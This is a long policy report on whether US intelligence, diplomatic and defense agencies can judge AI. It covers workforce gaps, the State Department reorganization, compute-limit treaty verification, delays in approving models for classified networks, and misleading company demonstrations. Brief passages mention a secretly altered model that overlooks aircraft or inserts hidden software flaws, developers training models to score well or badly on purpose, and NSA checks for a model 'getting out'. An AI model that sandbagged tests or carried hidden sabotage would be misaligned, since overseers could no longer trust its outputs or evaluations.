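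In March 2026, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, was trying to bring In-Q-Tel under her office, according to Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies' AI adoption*. The move might have helped the office learn what the agencies were buying, but the CIA and other critics warned that it could disrupt the firm's independence.

### Engineers who deploy AI and analysts who judge foreign AI

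An engineer who deploys AI starts with a working model and has to connect it to the agency's data, control what each user may see and find out where it fails. An analyst who assesses foreign AI may have only a research paper, some records of chip purchases, an intercepted message and an official's boast. The analyst has to use these to estimate what a Chinese laboratory can do now and what it will be able to do in two years. It helps to read Chinese, and the analyst must know how companies train models to judge whether a claimed result is plausible with the chips the laboratory has.

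An agency can easily end up with many deployment engineers and few such analysts. Deployment produces results a director can announce within months, such as the number of projects or users, while an assessment may take years to prove right or wrong. Contractors can also supply much of the labor for deployment. Agencies have tended to organize analysts by country, so spending two years studying machine learning may do little for a China specialist's chances of promotion. Companies also pay the most for people who have trained large models.

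Congress reinforced this preference in a December 2022 law on the intelligence workforce (50 U.S.C. § 3334o). The law requires the director to plan how to recruit and keep people whose main duties involve the "integration, maintenance, or use of artificial intelligence." A second plan must cover the expertise needed to speed up AI adoption. Neither provision mentions people who study a rival's AI.

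The law also required a report by January 1, 2024, giving, for each agency, the number and types of staff whose main duties include AI. That wording is broad enough to cover analysts of foreign AI, if the agencies chose to count them. The report also had to include an assessment of whether the supply of talent was good enough and would last. It goes to congressional committees, and the director may classify it.

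Ellis said that the CIA had doubled its intelligence reporting on foreign technology, which can include chips, cloud computing and cybersecurity as well as AI. But this does not mean the agency has more people who can judge those reports. If a spy inside a Chinese company sent a detailed account of a new AI training method, it would be of little use unless someone at headquarters could tell whether the method would work.

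In 2021 NSCAI recommended adding an executive for intelligence on emerging technology to the National Intelligence Council, which produces joint assessments for all the agencies. By July 2026 about 20 people had left the council or lost their posts, including the senior officers who oversaw analysis on China and Russia. The number who knew much about AI isn't public, but the cuts weakened the council, where technical specialists and China experts from different agencies would normally settle their disagreements. The cuts don't show whether a shortage of expertise has led to wrong estimates.

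### What one audit found

The December 2022 law on AI in the intelligence agencies also required their inspectors general to audit progress by December 2024. One published audit, the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the DEA's and FBI's Efforts to Integrate Artificial Intelligence* (2024), covers the FBI and the intelligence office of the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), both part of the intelligence community.

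As of September 2024, almost nine months after the workforce report was due, neither could meet the workforce provision because the director's office had not done its part, although both had sent it information about what they needed. The same problem held up nine of the other 14 provisions the auditors checked.

The FBI and the DEA both cited funding and the difficulty of hiring and keeping technical staff as the main administrative barriers to adopting AI. The FBI added that companies may build AI into their products, and that it seldom gets the technical details it needs to verify how. So both agencies had problems that other buyers face, despite their membership in the intelligence community. However, the audit is a poor guide to the NSA or the CIA, because the FBI is also a police force and the DEA's office is the smallest member of the community, with a single AI tool that another agency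 provided.

### The goal for 2025

NSCAI wanted an "AI-ready" intelligence community by 2025. Staff would have basic digital literacy, along with the computers and software to use AI at every stage of intelligence work, from choosing what to collect to delivering the finished report. The commissioners called the goal ambitious and warned that none of their recommendations would work without substantial reform of security clearances.

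The intelligence agencies have fallen short in adopting AI. The NGA came closest, since thousands of people were already using its software, but mainly to process and interpret images. The CIA produced its first AI-generated report in 2025, and its AI coworkers were still only planned the following April. *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's cybersecurity chief was still promising in September 2026 that AI would help analysts finish tasks "much faster." The Office of the Director of National Intelligence was drafting a directive on AI use in September 2024, and 18 months later it was still developing a framework to speed up adoption. Security clearances also remained slow.

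The commissioners set the goal before today's chatbots existed, and an agency that had met it with the tools of 2021 would have had to start again. The agencies are moving much faster now than they were in 2024. But nobody has published figures on how many intelligence staff have basic digital literacy, so outsiders can't judge whether the agencies have met that part of the goal.

### What secrecy about staffing hides

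The government classifies the exact size of each intelligence agency's workforce. NSA officials have said this helps hide American capabilities from adversaries. A count of AI specialists would reveal even more, since a foreign intelligence service could use it to work out what an agency could not do.

The secrecy also prevents outsiders from testing most of the claims made for these agencies. The NSA doesn't disclose how many mathematicians it employs, how many of them work on AI, or how many were among the 2,000 people who left. The CIA doesn't disclose how many of its 300 projects its own staff could maintain if a contractor withdrew. GAO could report publicly that Pentagon officials had failed to identify their AI workforce, but the public might never learn of the same problem at an intelligence agency.

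The congressional committees can see classified figures, but they need technical staff of their own to ask the right questions. A total of 500 AI personnel, for example, would sound impressive even if only ten of them could assess a Chinese model and the rest installed software.

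## Whether diplomatic services need their own technologists

Diplomats may have to convince allies of what intelligence analysts have learned about a Chinese laboratory's capabilities. In a June 2026 memorandum, the White House told the secretary of state to plan how to share the intelligence agencies' findings on foreign AI and work with allies against the threats. The memorandum also ordered an AI curriculum, but the State Department has no part in writing it. Its staff may be among those who take the course.

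### What diplomats have to explain

Much diplomatic work on AI depends on technical details. To persuade another government to stop selling chipmaking machines to China, a diplomat has to show that the machines matter and that China can't easily replace them. An officer in Beijing who reports on a new model has to judge whether its maker's claims are plausible. Governments sign statements about testing models at AI summits, and they argue over phrases such as "human control" in talks on military AI. That phrase means little unless somebody knows what an operator can check in the few seconds before a weapon fires.

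A dispute in summer 2026 shows how quickly such details come up. On June 12 the Trump administration barred foreigners from Anthropic's most advanced models, and the company suspended access to them worldwide. The administration soon lifted the ban, but European politicians complained that Washington held a "kill switch" over technology they relied on. On July 16 Secretary of State Marco Rubio sent diplomats talking points to use in reply, including "There is no government 'magic button,'" according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back on American tech 'kill switch' talk*.

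A European official could answer that the government had just cut off a model within hours or days. A diplomat with only the talking points would have little to say, but one who knew the technology could explain that customers who use a model on its maker's computers can lose it at any time, while those who have downloaded a model can keep running it. That answer is more honest, but it concedes much of the European case, because companies don't let customers download models like Mythos.

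### Generalists, specialists and rotation

Foreign services mostly recruit people for judgment, languages and writing, and rotate them between posts. Bjola and Kornprobst (2025), in *Studying Tech Diplomacy*, describe the diplomat as a trained generalist and the software developer as a narrow expert, and warn against assuming the two can have a meaningful conversation. The US Foreign Service has traditionally sorted its generalists into consular, economic, management, political and public diplomacy tracks, with none for technology. Tours usually last two or three years.

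A British government notice, *Change of His Majesty's Ambassador to Denmark*, gives the career of one diplomat, Victoria Billing. Between 2015 and 2025 she held five jobs: deputy head of the Mediterranean department, private secretary to the foreign secretary, a post in the Brexit department, ambassador to Senegal, and a director for part of Europe. Such a career is good preparation for running an embassy, but if she had spent 2015 to 2017 learning about semiconductors, she would have had little use for that knowledge in her next four jobs.

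Defenders of this system argue that other agencies already employ the experts and that diplomats only need to call them. In Computer Weekly's *US government launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*, David Small, a board member at the security firm Xcape, compared hiring cyber experts into the State Department to asking "a career diplomat to debug a kernel panic" (an operating system crash). A technologist with no negotiating experience may also concede more than a generalist diplomat would. In 1958 the United States sent scientists to Geneva without a senior diplomat, and the Soviets held the United States to the scientists' provisional findings.

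One argument for diplomatic services having their own specialists is that other agencies have their own interests. The Commerce Department promotes American exports as well as controlling them, and the NSA may want to preserve a security flaw that it exploits. A diplomat who can't follow the technical argument has to accept whichever agency's account arrives first. In October 2020 Christopher Ford, then an assistant secretary of state, said the State Department needed "full-time specialist expertise" on AI and other emerging technologies, the Arms Control Association reported.

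A full career track for technologists may go too far, because a foreign service has few senior technology posts and ambitious officers would see that their chances of promotion were limited. By January 2024, the State Department had taken the milder step of making fluency in cyber topics one of its criteria for choosing ambassadors, which gives generalists a reason to learn the subject without leaving the main career track.

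### The State Department before 2025

For a long time the State Department mainly borrowed scientists. The American Association for the Advancement of Science placed researchers there for a year or two, and the Jefferson Science Fellowship, created in 2003, brought in university professors for a year. Both groups left soon after learning how the department worked. The Federation of American Scientists complained that science and technology remained concentrated in particular offices and people, which limited their use in foreign policy.

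Other borrowed technologists worked on the department's own equipment. Fellows from the U.S. Digital Corps helped it explore satellite internet and other ways to keep overseas posts connected. That work is useful, but it doesn't prepare anyone to negotiate about AI.

The State Department opened a small cyber office in 2011. In 2019 it proposed an 80-person bureau for cyberspace security and emerging technology, but GAO found that the department had neither consulted the other agencies involved nor shown what evidence the plan relied on. The department revised the plan and in April 2022 opened the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy under an ambassador-at-large, a post that requires Senate confirmation. The bureau had 108 positions and about $24 million a year, according to Love-Grayer (2025), a GAO director, in *Cyber Diplomacy*.

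In January 2023 the department added an Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology, which covered AI, quantum computing and biotechnology and reported directly to the secretary. IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, noted that the envoy's post was still empty and that the deputy who set up the office, Seth Center, had a doctorate in diplomatic history. Center had been a senior adviser to the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, so he knew AI policy well, though not necessarily how companies train models.

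The bureau's most ambitious idea was to put a trained cyber and digital policy officer in every embassy by the end of 2024. It created a course at the Foreign Service Institute, the department's school for diplomats, and had trained more than 250 officers by March 2025. That is more than the number of American embassies, but it doesn't prove that each one had a trained officer. Many of those who took the course in 2023 have probably moved to new posts, and unless the department keeps training their successors, the network will shrink as officers rotate.

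It is hard to tell how much the bureau achieved. Its officials said its status had helped cut through bureaucracy and raise technical literacy. It also worked with Denmark on a pledge about technology and democracy that drew signatories from over 100 countries. GAO thought it was too early to tell whether the bureau was making measurable progress on the department's cyber strategy. Love-Grayer also reported that the bureau and the envoy's office overlapped on AI.

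### The 2025 reorganization

In April 2025 Rubio announced a reorganization that would cut 15% of the State Department's domestic staff, according to Nextgov/FCW's *State Department moves cyber and intelligence bureaus under agencywide reorg* (2025). The new organization chart no longer showed the Foreign Service Institute as a separate office, and the department would not tell FedScoop whether its science advisory work would move elsewhere.

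The department laid off more than 1,300 people that July (Fortune, 2025). Cybersecurity Dive counted between nine and 11 of them in the cyber bureau, or about a tenth of its authorized positions. They included five of the eight people who handled relations with individual countries and regions. The department also fired all five civil servants in the technology envoy's office, while some Foreign Service officers stayed. Civil servants in Washington don't rotate, so the department dismissed the staff most likely to remember what an ally agreed to three years earlier.

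The breakup of the bureau probably did more damage than the layoffs. This is where its work went:

| Work | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Responses to cyberattacks, rules for states in cyberspace | Cyber bureau, under the deputy secretary | Bureau of Emerging Threats, under the under secretary for arms control |
| Internet governance, technical standards, digital economy | Cyber bureau | Smaller cyber bureau, under the economic under secretary |
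| Foreign cyber aid | Cyber bureau | Smaller cyber bureau |
| Internet freedom | Cyber bureau | Mostly the under secretary for public diplomacy's staff |
| AI, quantum computing, biotechnology | Envoy, under the secretary | Misuse and threats: Bureau of Emerging Threats |

The department said many of the offices it was closing were duplicative or outdated, and GAO had indeed found overlaps. But Chris Painter, the top American cyber diplomat from 2011 to 2017, called the split "a recipe for turf wars" because the people who respond to a hack and the people who negotiate technical standards now answer to different under secretaries.

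The State Department's Bureau of Emerging Threats formally opened in March 2026 with five offices, for cybersecurity, critical infrastructure, disruptive technology, space security and threat assessment. Its head, Anny Vu, is a career diplomat who had recently run the embassy in Beijing, according to JNS's *US State Department launches Bureau of Emerging Threats*. Vu probably understands Chinese officials much better than an AI researcher would. The department did not disclose the bureau's budget or staffing, so outsiders can't tell whether anyone in the disruptive technology office has trained or tested an AI model.

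The cyber bureau had no ambassador from the start of the administration until August 7, 2026, when the Senate confirmed Adam Cassady, a telecommunications official. When senators asked him in April whether China should get advanced American chips, he replied, "I don't have a strong point of view on that topic yet" (Matishak, *US cyber ambassador nominee Cassady confirmed in Senate*, 2026). Nominees often avoid answering such questions. Cassady also may not be the one who decides chip policy, since Jacob Helberg, the under secretary for economic affairs, is the architect of Pax Silica, an American-led partnership on supply chains for chips and AI (Seth, *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep AI lead*, 2026).

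The State Department has trained roughly 55,000 people in generative AI and offers them its own chatbot, StateChat, according to Nextgov/FCW's *How the State Department is Putting AI to Work*. This helps officers draft cables faster, but it does little to help them judge whether a Chinese company's claim in a cable is true.

### Denmark's ambassador to the technology companies

In 2017 Denmark appointed the world's first national technology ambassador, Casper Klynge, to build direct ties with companies such as Facebook and Apple, according to Fortune's *Why Silicon Valley Carries More Weight on the Global Stage Than Some Countries* (2017). Mountain View Voice's *Denmark’s ambassador to Silicon Valley is articulate, level-headed and done playing nice* (2018) noted that Klynge was a career diplomat who had served in Kosovo, Darfur and Afghanistan's Helmand province. In *Diplomacy in the Digital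 Age*, Klynge, Ekman and Waedegaard (2020) argued that fast-moving technology and powerful companies had left traditional foreign services with a "diplomatic deficit."

*Denmark's 'techplomacy' efforts should confront inequalities*, a brief by the Danish research institute DIIS, concluded that technology companies did not want diplomatic relations and that poor access to their leaders had hurt Denmark's plans. A country of six million people can offer Apple little that its lobbyists don't already get. In 2021 Denmark adopted a more critical strategy, which Nordot summarized as holding companies to their social responsibilities, protecting democracy and keeping citizens secure.

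The office has lasted, though. An August 2026 chart from the Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs places it under the political director, alongside security policy and economic security. Its current head, Anne Marie Engtoft Meldgaard, has staff in Silicon Valley, Copenhagen and Beijing. On its *Team* page, the office describes them as a mixture of career diplomats, technology experts, entrepreneurs and security professionals. Mixing them in one small office lets the diplomats consult specialists every day, which they could not do if they only had a phone contact at another agency.

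Most of the evidence for the office's success comes from the office itself. In *KPI 6*, it reports sending home about 20 cables and analyses a year, twice its target. That figure measures the staff's output but not its accuracy. According to *KPI 4*, the office also arranged a meeting between a Danish minister and Atom Computing, a quantum computing company that later put its European offices in Copenhagen. The company may have had other reasons to choose the city.

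More than two dozen countries have since appointed technology diplomats, but often for a different job. Australia's foreign ministry concentrates on cyber affairs, such as promoting international law and building confidence between states, according to Bjola and Kornprobst. This work is closer to ordinary diplomacy and doesn't depend on chief executives agreeing to meet. Bjola and Kornprobst pose a question for researchers about whether such work has a lasting effect on international relations, so the Australian model has no proven advantage over the Danish one.

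### Negotiating a limit on training runs

Suppose the United States and China agree in principle that neither will allow anyone to use more than 10<sup>26</sup> calculations to train a model. Their negotiators would then have to settle at least six technical questions. The middle column of this table is a judgment based on each office's purpose.

| Question | Who at the State Department could start | Who would have to help |
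|---|---|---|
| Which calculations count toward the limit? | Treaty lawyers, disruptive technology office | Engineers who have trained large models |
| How fast should the limit fall as training becomes more efficient? | Disruptive technology office | The Commerce Department's testing center |
| How many suitable chips does each side have? | Intelligence bureau, economic staff | CIA, NSA, Commerce Department |
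| How can inspectors tell training from ordinary use of a model? | Arms control verification staff | Data center engineers, national laboratories |
| How can they check without learning company secrets? | Verification staff, lawyers | Chip designers, national laboratories |
| How much could a cheater gain before getting caught? | Threat assessment office | NSA, Pentagon |

A treaty limit on the computation used to train an AI model is easy to get wrong in several ways. A company could train a model to just under the limit, then continue training it under a new name. After the main training, developers have a model produce huge numbers of practice answers and train it on the good ones, and a treaty could either include or exclude the computation used to produce those answers. Chips can also do more calculations per second when they use less precise numbers, so the treaty must say whether a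 less precise calculation counts as much as a more precise one.

Inspections are harder still, because the answers affect one another. If each chip manages 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> calculations a second in practice, reaching the limit takes about 2.9 million chip-days, which is 96 days for a company with 30,000 chips and 29 days for one with 100,000. Inspectors who visited every 90 days would probably find the smaller company still training. The larger one could train a model with twice the permitted computation in 58 days and return its chips to ordinary work before the next visit.

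A diplomat who sent the questions about chips and inspections to different agencies might receive two correct answers and still accept a useless treaty. Late in the talks, when there is no time to consult six offices, the Chinese delegation could also offer a higher limit in exchange for fewer inspections. The American delegation needs someone who can calculate the effects of such a trade on the spot.

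The delegation would also have trouble with vocabulary. In September 2026 the department told diplomats in its international organizations bureau to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence," according to ABC News' *US diplomats told to use term 'super intelligence' not 'artificial intelligence'* (2026). It extended the rule to the whole department in October, as DiMolfetta and Heckman reported in *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (2026). Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any person, so a foreign official could easily mistake an American proposal about ordinary models for one about such a system. The order exempts legal language, which should prevent this confusion in the treaty itself but not in the months of letters and speeches before it.

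The national laboratories or the Commerce Department could lend most of the specialists for the length of the talks, so the State Department would not need engineers in every embassy. Asking the AI companies is riskier, because they would learn the American position on a limit that could cost them billions of dollars. But negotiations can last for years, and most of the diplomats who began them would rotate out before the end. The State Department would need perhaps a handful of permanent technologists who stayed throughout, knew which expert to call, and remembered why the delegation had rejected earlier proposals, such as 90-day inspections.

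## Whether secrecy rules let staff use the models they must judge

A technologist who stayed at the State Department for ten years would still fall behind if the department's computers had only last year's models. Access to current models may therefore matter more than hiring. On this view, agencies already have capable people, but they misjudge AI because they have never tried a current model on their own work.

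An anonymous official who pays for Claude at home told Vincent in September 2026 that they can do in 20 minutes there what takes four hours on government systems. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot portal, had no API (a connection through which other software can send requests to a model), and the official could not build agents or use the portal inside an email inbox. Staff had created 100,000 agents on GenAI.mil by April, according to Harper, so the official probably meant agents that work across several programs. The time comparison is one person's estimate, and the work at home can't have been identical, because the official should not have been taking sensitive files there.

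The missing API matters most to people who test models. Evaluators need one to run the same problem hundreds of times, attach tools and compare scores. Typing into a chat window gives them only an impression of how well a model performs.

### How a commercial model reaches a classified network

Pentagon staff can't send sensitive material to the public ChatGPT, so they need a separate copy of the model in a cloud the Pentagon has approved.

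The Pentagon sorts cloud services into Impact Levels, according to how sensitive their information is and how much harm its loss or corruption would do. The Defense Information Systems Agency sets the requirements in its *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025). Level 5 is for sensitive information that is not classified, such as personnel files, and for unclassified national security systems. Level 6 is for information classified up to Secret. The guide does not cover information above Secret, for which the intelligence agencies have their own rules. Level 7 is a "semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026).

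A service then needs two approvals. DISA first assesses whether it is secure enough for Pentagon information and, if so, grants a provisional authorization. That authorization covers one service, not the company that sells it, so an AI product that runs in an approved cloud still needs its own. Next, an official in the organization that wants the product must sign an authorization to operate, accepting the risk to that organization's information. An Army hospital and a bomber wing could reasonably reach different decisions about the same product.

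On a classified network, the model also has to work without the internet. It can't search the web or send a hard question to its maker's data center, so the network needs enough chips of its own to run it. Updates are also harder than for the public version, which a company can replace overnight. People with clearances have to bring the new version into the closed network, and DISA's rules put changes to an approved service through a control process.

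### Where the months go

OpenAI announced on February 9, 2026 that it would bring ChatGPT to GenAI.mil. The Pentagon launched the product, ChatGPT Mil, 203 days later, on August 31. As late as June, an OpenAI official expected it to launch in early July, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). xAI's Grok took longer, arriving the same day as ChatGPT even though Pentagon officials had agreed to add it around December 2025.

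A former defense official who had taken part in such tests called the process "arduous." Engineers have to find computing power, keep track of users and their security conditions, gather the data the model will draw on, and anticipate what people will ask. DISA builds the environment while the NSA looks for ways an attacker could get in or the model could get out.

Secrecy causes only part of this delay. The Pentagon is also short of computing power. Cameron Stanley, its chief digital and AI officer, told a conference in September, "We don't have the capacity." Contracts take time too. Looser secrecy rules would not fix either problem.

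Officials also learn little about the model itself from the months of review. Level 5 approval concerns the environment and the information it may hold, "not which model is more accurate," as eWeek's *Pentagon Adds ChatGPT Mil and Grok to Its Secure AI Platform* points out. After approval, officials know that the system is unlikely to leak but still have to find out whether it gives good answers.

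### The delay in model generations

The timeline for OpenAI's GPT-4o is fairly complete because Microsoft offers OpenAI's models to agencies through its own government clouds. *Azure OpenAI Service now authorized for all U.S. Government data classification levels* (Phillips, 2025) and Microsoft (2025) list the approval dates below.

| Step | Date | Time since public release | Newer OpenAI models by then |
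|---|---|---|---|
| Public release of GPT-4o | May 13, 2024 | – | – |
| Microsoft's OpenAI service approved for Levels 4 and 5 | September 2024 | 4 months | o1-preview, released that month |
| Service approved for Top Secret, with GPT-4o | January 16, 2025 | 8 months | o1 |
| Service approved for Secret (Level 6) | Early February 2025 | Almost 9 months | o1, o3-mini |

Intelligence analysts were therefore about one generation behind on the first day they could use GPT-4o with Top Secret material. The o1 models were OpenAI's first to reason at length before answering, which made them much better at mathematics and programming. The table also gives only the earliest dates anyone could start.

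Top Secret approval came before Secret approval, even though Top Secret information is more sensitive. Different authorities ran the two reviews, so the wait must depend partly on who is reviewing and how urgently they want the product.

An earlier model, GPT-4, took longer. Microsoft needed 18 months to make it available in its Top Secret cloud, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD’s AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). The wait after GPT-4's public release may have been shorter, since Microsoft could have started work before then.

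A lag of one generation can badly mislead someone who has to judge a threat. An analyst who tried GPT-4o in its first weeks on the Top Secret network could have concluded that AI was bad at hacking. That was a fair judgment of GPT-4o, but relying on it in 2026, when Mythos Preview appeared, would have been dangerous.

In January 2026 Secretary Hegseth ordered the CDAO to arrange for staff to get the latest models within 30 days of public release. Under the department's AI strategy, delivery on that schedule will be a "primary procurement criterion" for future models (Department of War, 2026). Hegseth listed authorizations to operate among the "blockers" and created a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by law.

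If a company released a new model every 60 days, roughly the interval between Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, a 30-day delay would mean that staff had its newest model half the time. With a 203-day delay, the company would have released three newer models by the time staff received the first. But ChatGPT Mil's delay was for a new product, and later versions should need less work now that the environment exists. The Pentagon did not say in its launch announcement which OpenAI model the product uses, so it is hard to tell how far behind the public version it started.

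Classified systems aren't always the last to get new models. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, said in September that the Maven targeting system had moved off Anthropic's models months earlier and that its users had since tried Grok and newer versions of ChatGPT. OpenAI's models may therefore have reached a classified targeting system before they reached the portal staff use for routine work such as writing travel requests. The Pentagon had a strong reason to hurry with Maven because it had banned Anthropic, the previous supplier.

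### From bans to 1.7 million users

The military first responded to public chatbots with caution. In September 2023 the Space Force temporarily barred staff from using web-based AI tools on government computers, citing risks to its data. The following year, the Air Force Research Laboratory started an experimental chatbot for unclassified work. James Mazol, Michael's deputy, later called such models "homebrew."

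Mazol said about 80,000 people in the department used generative AI when the second Trump administration began. Rogelberg (2026) reports in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use* that Michael gave the same figure for December 2025. Either the number of users barely grew during 2025 or one of the dates is wrong.

GenAI.mil opened on December 9, 2025 with one product, Google's Gemini for Government. Officials promised that Claude, ChatGPT and Grok would be added soon, according to Vincent's *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (2026). The dispute with Anthropic kept Claude out.

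On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements to put AI from seven companies on its Secret and more highly classified networks. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA, OpenAI, SpaceX (which owns xAI) and the start-up Reflection. Oracle joined hours later. Some of the companies already had contracts, while others were still working out the details. The Pentagon did not say when staff would have the models.

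The eight companies offer less choice of frontier models than it might seem, since several mainly supply chips or cloud computing. But Michael said the group also included providers of open models, which could do more to build expertise than another chatbot, because an agency can keep studying its own copy after a contract ends.

The portal's number of users grew quickly and then leveled off. More than a million people had used it by February (Air & Space Forces Magazine, *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*), more than 1.3 million by May (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*), and almost 1.7 million by July 2 (Kelley, 2026, *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). The total was still 1.7 million in late September, or about 57% of the department's three million personnel. The half-million "power users," who seemed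 to use AI nearly every day, were one in six of all personnel.

The total includes anyone who has ever used the portal, so a person who asked one question in December counts as much as a daily user. The half-million figure is more informative, but it doesn't measure what those people have learned. Michael's example of a good use was a report to Congress, which he said would take five hours with AI instead of 200. Rogelberg cautioned that the quality of such work remained unproven. People who draft reports this way learn that a model writes quickly, and they may notice its mistakes, but they don't learn whether it could hack into a power company.

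Mythos Preview is a better test of the claim about access. The NSA had access but still needed Anthropic's engineers. But CISA's staff, however skilled, could not learn from the model while they waited for it. Access is cheap compared with hiring, and agencies should probably provide it first, but it will help people who use models more than those who must test them or judge their strategic effects.

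The strongest evidence for the access view would come from comparing how well officials with and without access to current models predict what the next model will do. The Pentagon instead publishes the number of users.

### Progress on the June 2026 order

The June memorandum set an October 3 deadline for revising how agencies buy models, so an agency could meet it while its staff still used old models.

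By September, GenAI.mil had gone from one company's models to three, and Michael said that Maven's users had a choice as well. But on September 22, eleven days before the deadline, Mazol was still describing plans for the classified networks, saying "we're going to proliferate frontier models" to the Secret and Top Secret networks and to special access programs, which have extra restrictions. Hegseth had said in January that GenAI.mil would serve staff "at all classification levels," but in late August it was still a Level 5 platform for unclassified work, according to Military Times' *The military's ChatGPT is now live via the Pentagon's GenAI platform* (2026).

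The White House also gave officials until early September to plan how every national security agency would get enough advanced computing, including new high-security facilities. Stanley complained about capacity later that month. These facilities take much longer to build than to plan, so the shortage could limit classified use for years even if approvals were instant.

### The case for the rules

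A question can give away a secret even if it includes no secret document. An officer who asks a public chatbot how much fuel twelve destroyers would need at a certain port next month has revealed a plan to whoever can read the company's logs. Many commercial AI products stored users' prompts and trained on them, which was a major early worry for Pentagon security officials, according to Breaking Defense. OpenAI promises that data on GenAI.mil will stay inside the government's environment and will not be used to train its public models.

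Tampering could be worse than a leak. Somebody who secretly altered a model could make it overlook a certain type of aircraft or write software with a hidden flaw, and users might not notice for months. A closed network is a stronger safeguard than the contract terms the June memorandum calls for, because the company can't reach the model at all. But this separation also slows the updates staff need, and no rule can entirely remove that trade-off.

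Agencies could still avoid much of the loss of knowledge, because staff can learn most of what they need about a model without using secrets. A China analyst could ask a new model to summarize published Chinese research and check the result. A network defender could test it on flaws that companies fixed years ago. DISA's lowest level, Level 2, already allows publicly releasable information in commercial clouds that users reach over the internet. Agencies could offer the newest models there soon after release, with strict limits on what staff may enter, while the slower reviews continued. Staff would still have to wait to see how a model handles their own classified files, and some would probably break the limits.

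### Test results that can't travel

Secrecy also keeps AI companies from learning what agencies know. An OpenAI researcher without a clearance can't be told what the NSA knows about how foreign hackers use AI, and might spend months guarding against the wrong attack. The NSA's classified hacking test adds to this problem, because a company that isn't told its model's score can't fix whatever worried the testers.

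The White House told agencies to partner with willing companies, which could include sharing threat intelligence and help with vetting personnel. Vetting may catch a spy, but it doesn't by itself give anyone access to classified results. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reports that in August the White House was working with companies on secret safety measures while lawmakers criticized its approach as "ad-hoc."

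Results may not reach other officials either. Suppose an Air Force contracting officer with a Secret clearance is considering a programming tool whose model did alarmingly well on the NSA's hacking test. If the NSA keeps the score on a Top Secret network, the officer can't see it and may not know it exists, and would have to rely on the seller's account. Protecting the company's secrets can add another obstacle, because the president's June 2 executive order makes early government access to models subject to nondisclosure requirements, according to Mayer Brown's *President Trump signs executive order on advanced AI innovation and security* (2026).

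There are good reasons to keep the questions in such tests secret, but they apply much less to the conclusion. The questions could reveal which attacks American hackers consider feasible, and a developer who had seen them could train a model to do well or badly on purpose. Intelligence agencies often put a "tear line" in a report, below which they write a version without sources or methods for readers with lower clearances. The NSA could likewise tell the contracting officer not to connect the tool to certain networks, and leave out which task the model had completed.

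The June 5 memorandum lets officials publish the government's standard testing methods "where appropriate" after a White House review. In October the Pentagon began a pilot program that uses AI to manage classification, and officials blamed outdated procedures for "dysfunction" in the memo announcing it (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*). Software that suggested which paragraphs were safe to share could make tear-line versions quicker to write, but officials would first have to find out how often it wrongly marks secret paragraphs as safe.

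## Whether officials can check what companies tell them

Officials who can't try a model or see its classified test results have to rely on what its maker tells and shows them. Senior officials are often in this position because they have little time to test models, and the ones that matter most to them may not be public yet. According to The Japan Times (2025), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told President-elect Trump on a 25-minute call in January 2025 that the industry would achieve artificial general intelligence during Trump's term. Nobody could have tested that forecast at the time, though it may turn out to be right.

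### How a true demonstration can mislead

The company chooses which examples to show officials. Suppose a model completes a certain cyberattack in one attempt out of 20. A company that has the model try the attack 50 times has a 92% chance of recording at least one success, and can show officials that recording without saying anything false. The officials will learn that the model can carry out the attack, but not how rarely it succeeds.

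In July 2026 Sam Altman was due to brief the Trump administration on OpenAI's strongest model and push for its quick approval, according to *What OpenAI will show the White House this week* (Constantin, 2026). The briefing was to center on the model's disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, an 80-year-old problem in geometry. Outside mathematicians had verified the proof, so officials did not have to rely on OpenAI's claim that it was correct. But a single proof doesn't show how often the model fails at similar problems.

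Altman also planned to promote teams of AI agents. According to company data, OpenAI's legal, finance and recruiting departments did more than 85% of their AI work through agents. This figure excludes work done without AI, but an official could easily read it as the share of all the departments' work. If staff used AI for only a tenth of their work, agents would do about 9% of the total.

The conditions of a demonstration matter as much as the examples it uses. Engineers who know the model well can write the instructions, connect the right tools and give it as much computing power as it needs. A military unit that buys the model may have messy data, a slow network and nobody who knows how to phrase a request.

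Companies also have different reasons to excite or frighten officials. Altman and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, both spoke at a G20 meeting of technology ministers in September 2026. Huang warned against fear-driven messages and said the "worst outcome" was to be left behind, while Altman called OpenAI "the pragmatic centrists," according to Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). Nvidia sells chips worldwide, so it gains if every country hurries to build AI. OpenAI gains if governments see it as the developer they can trust. Both may have been sincere, but officials should expect their advice to suit their businesses.

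Warnings about a technology can also help sell it. Andrew Marantz, who profiled Altman with Ronan Farrow for *The New Yorker* in April 2026, said that Altman used to ask for regulation on the grounds that his technology was so frightening. Marantz called this "a counterintuitively very good sales pitch" in WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman's Trust Issues at OpenAI*.

### The "AGI Manhattan Project" claim

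The *New Yorker* profile also reports that in 2017 Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project," and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government money to keep up. According to the magazine's account, relayed in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026), Altman said "I've heard things" when officials asked for evidence. He made similar claims in several meetings and promised proof that never came. Officials were able to check and found no evidence of such a project. One told the magazine that the claim "was just being used as a sales pitch."

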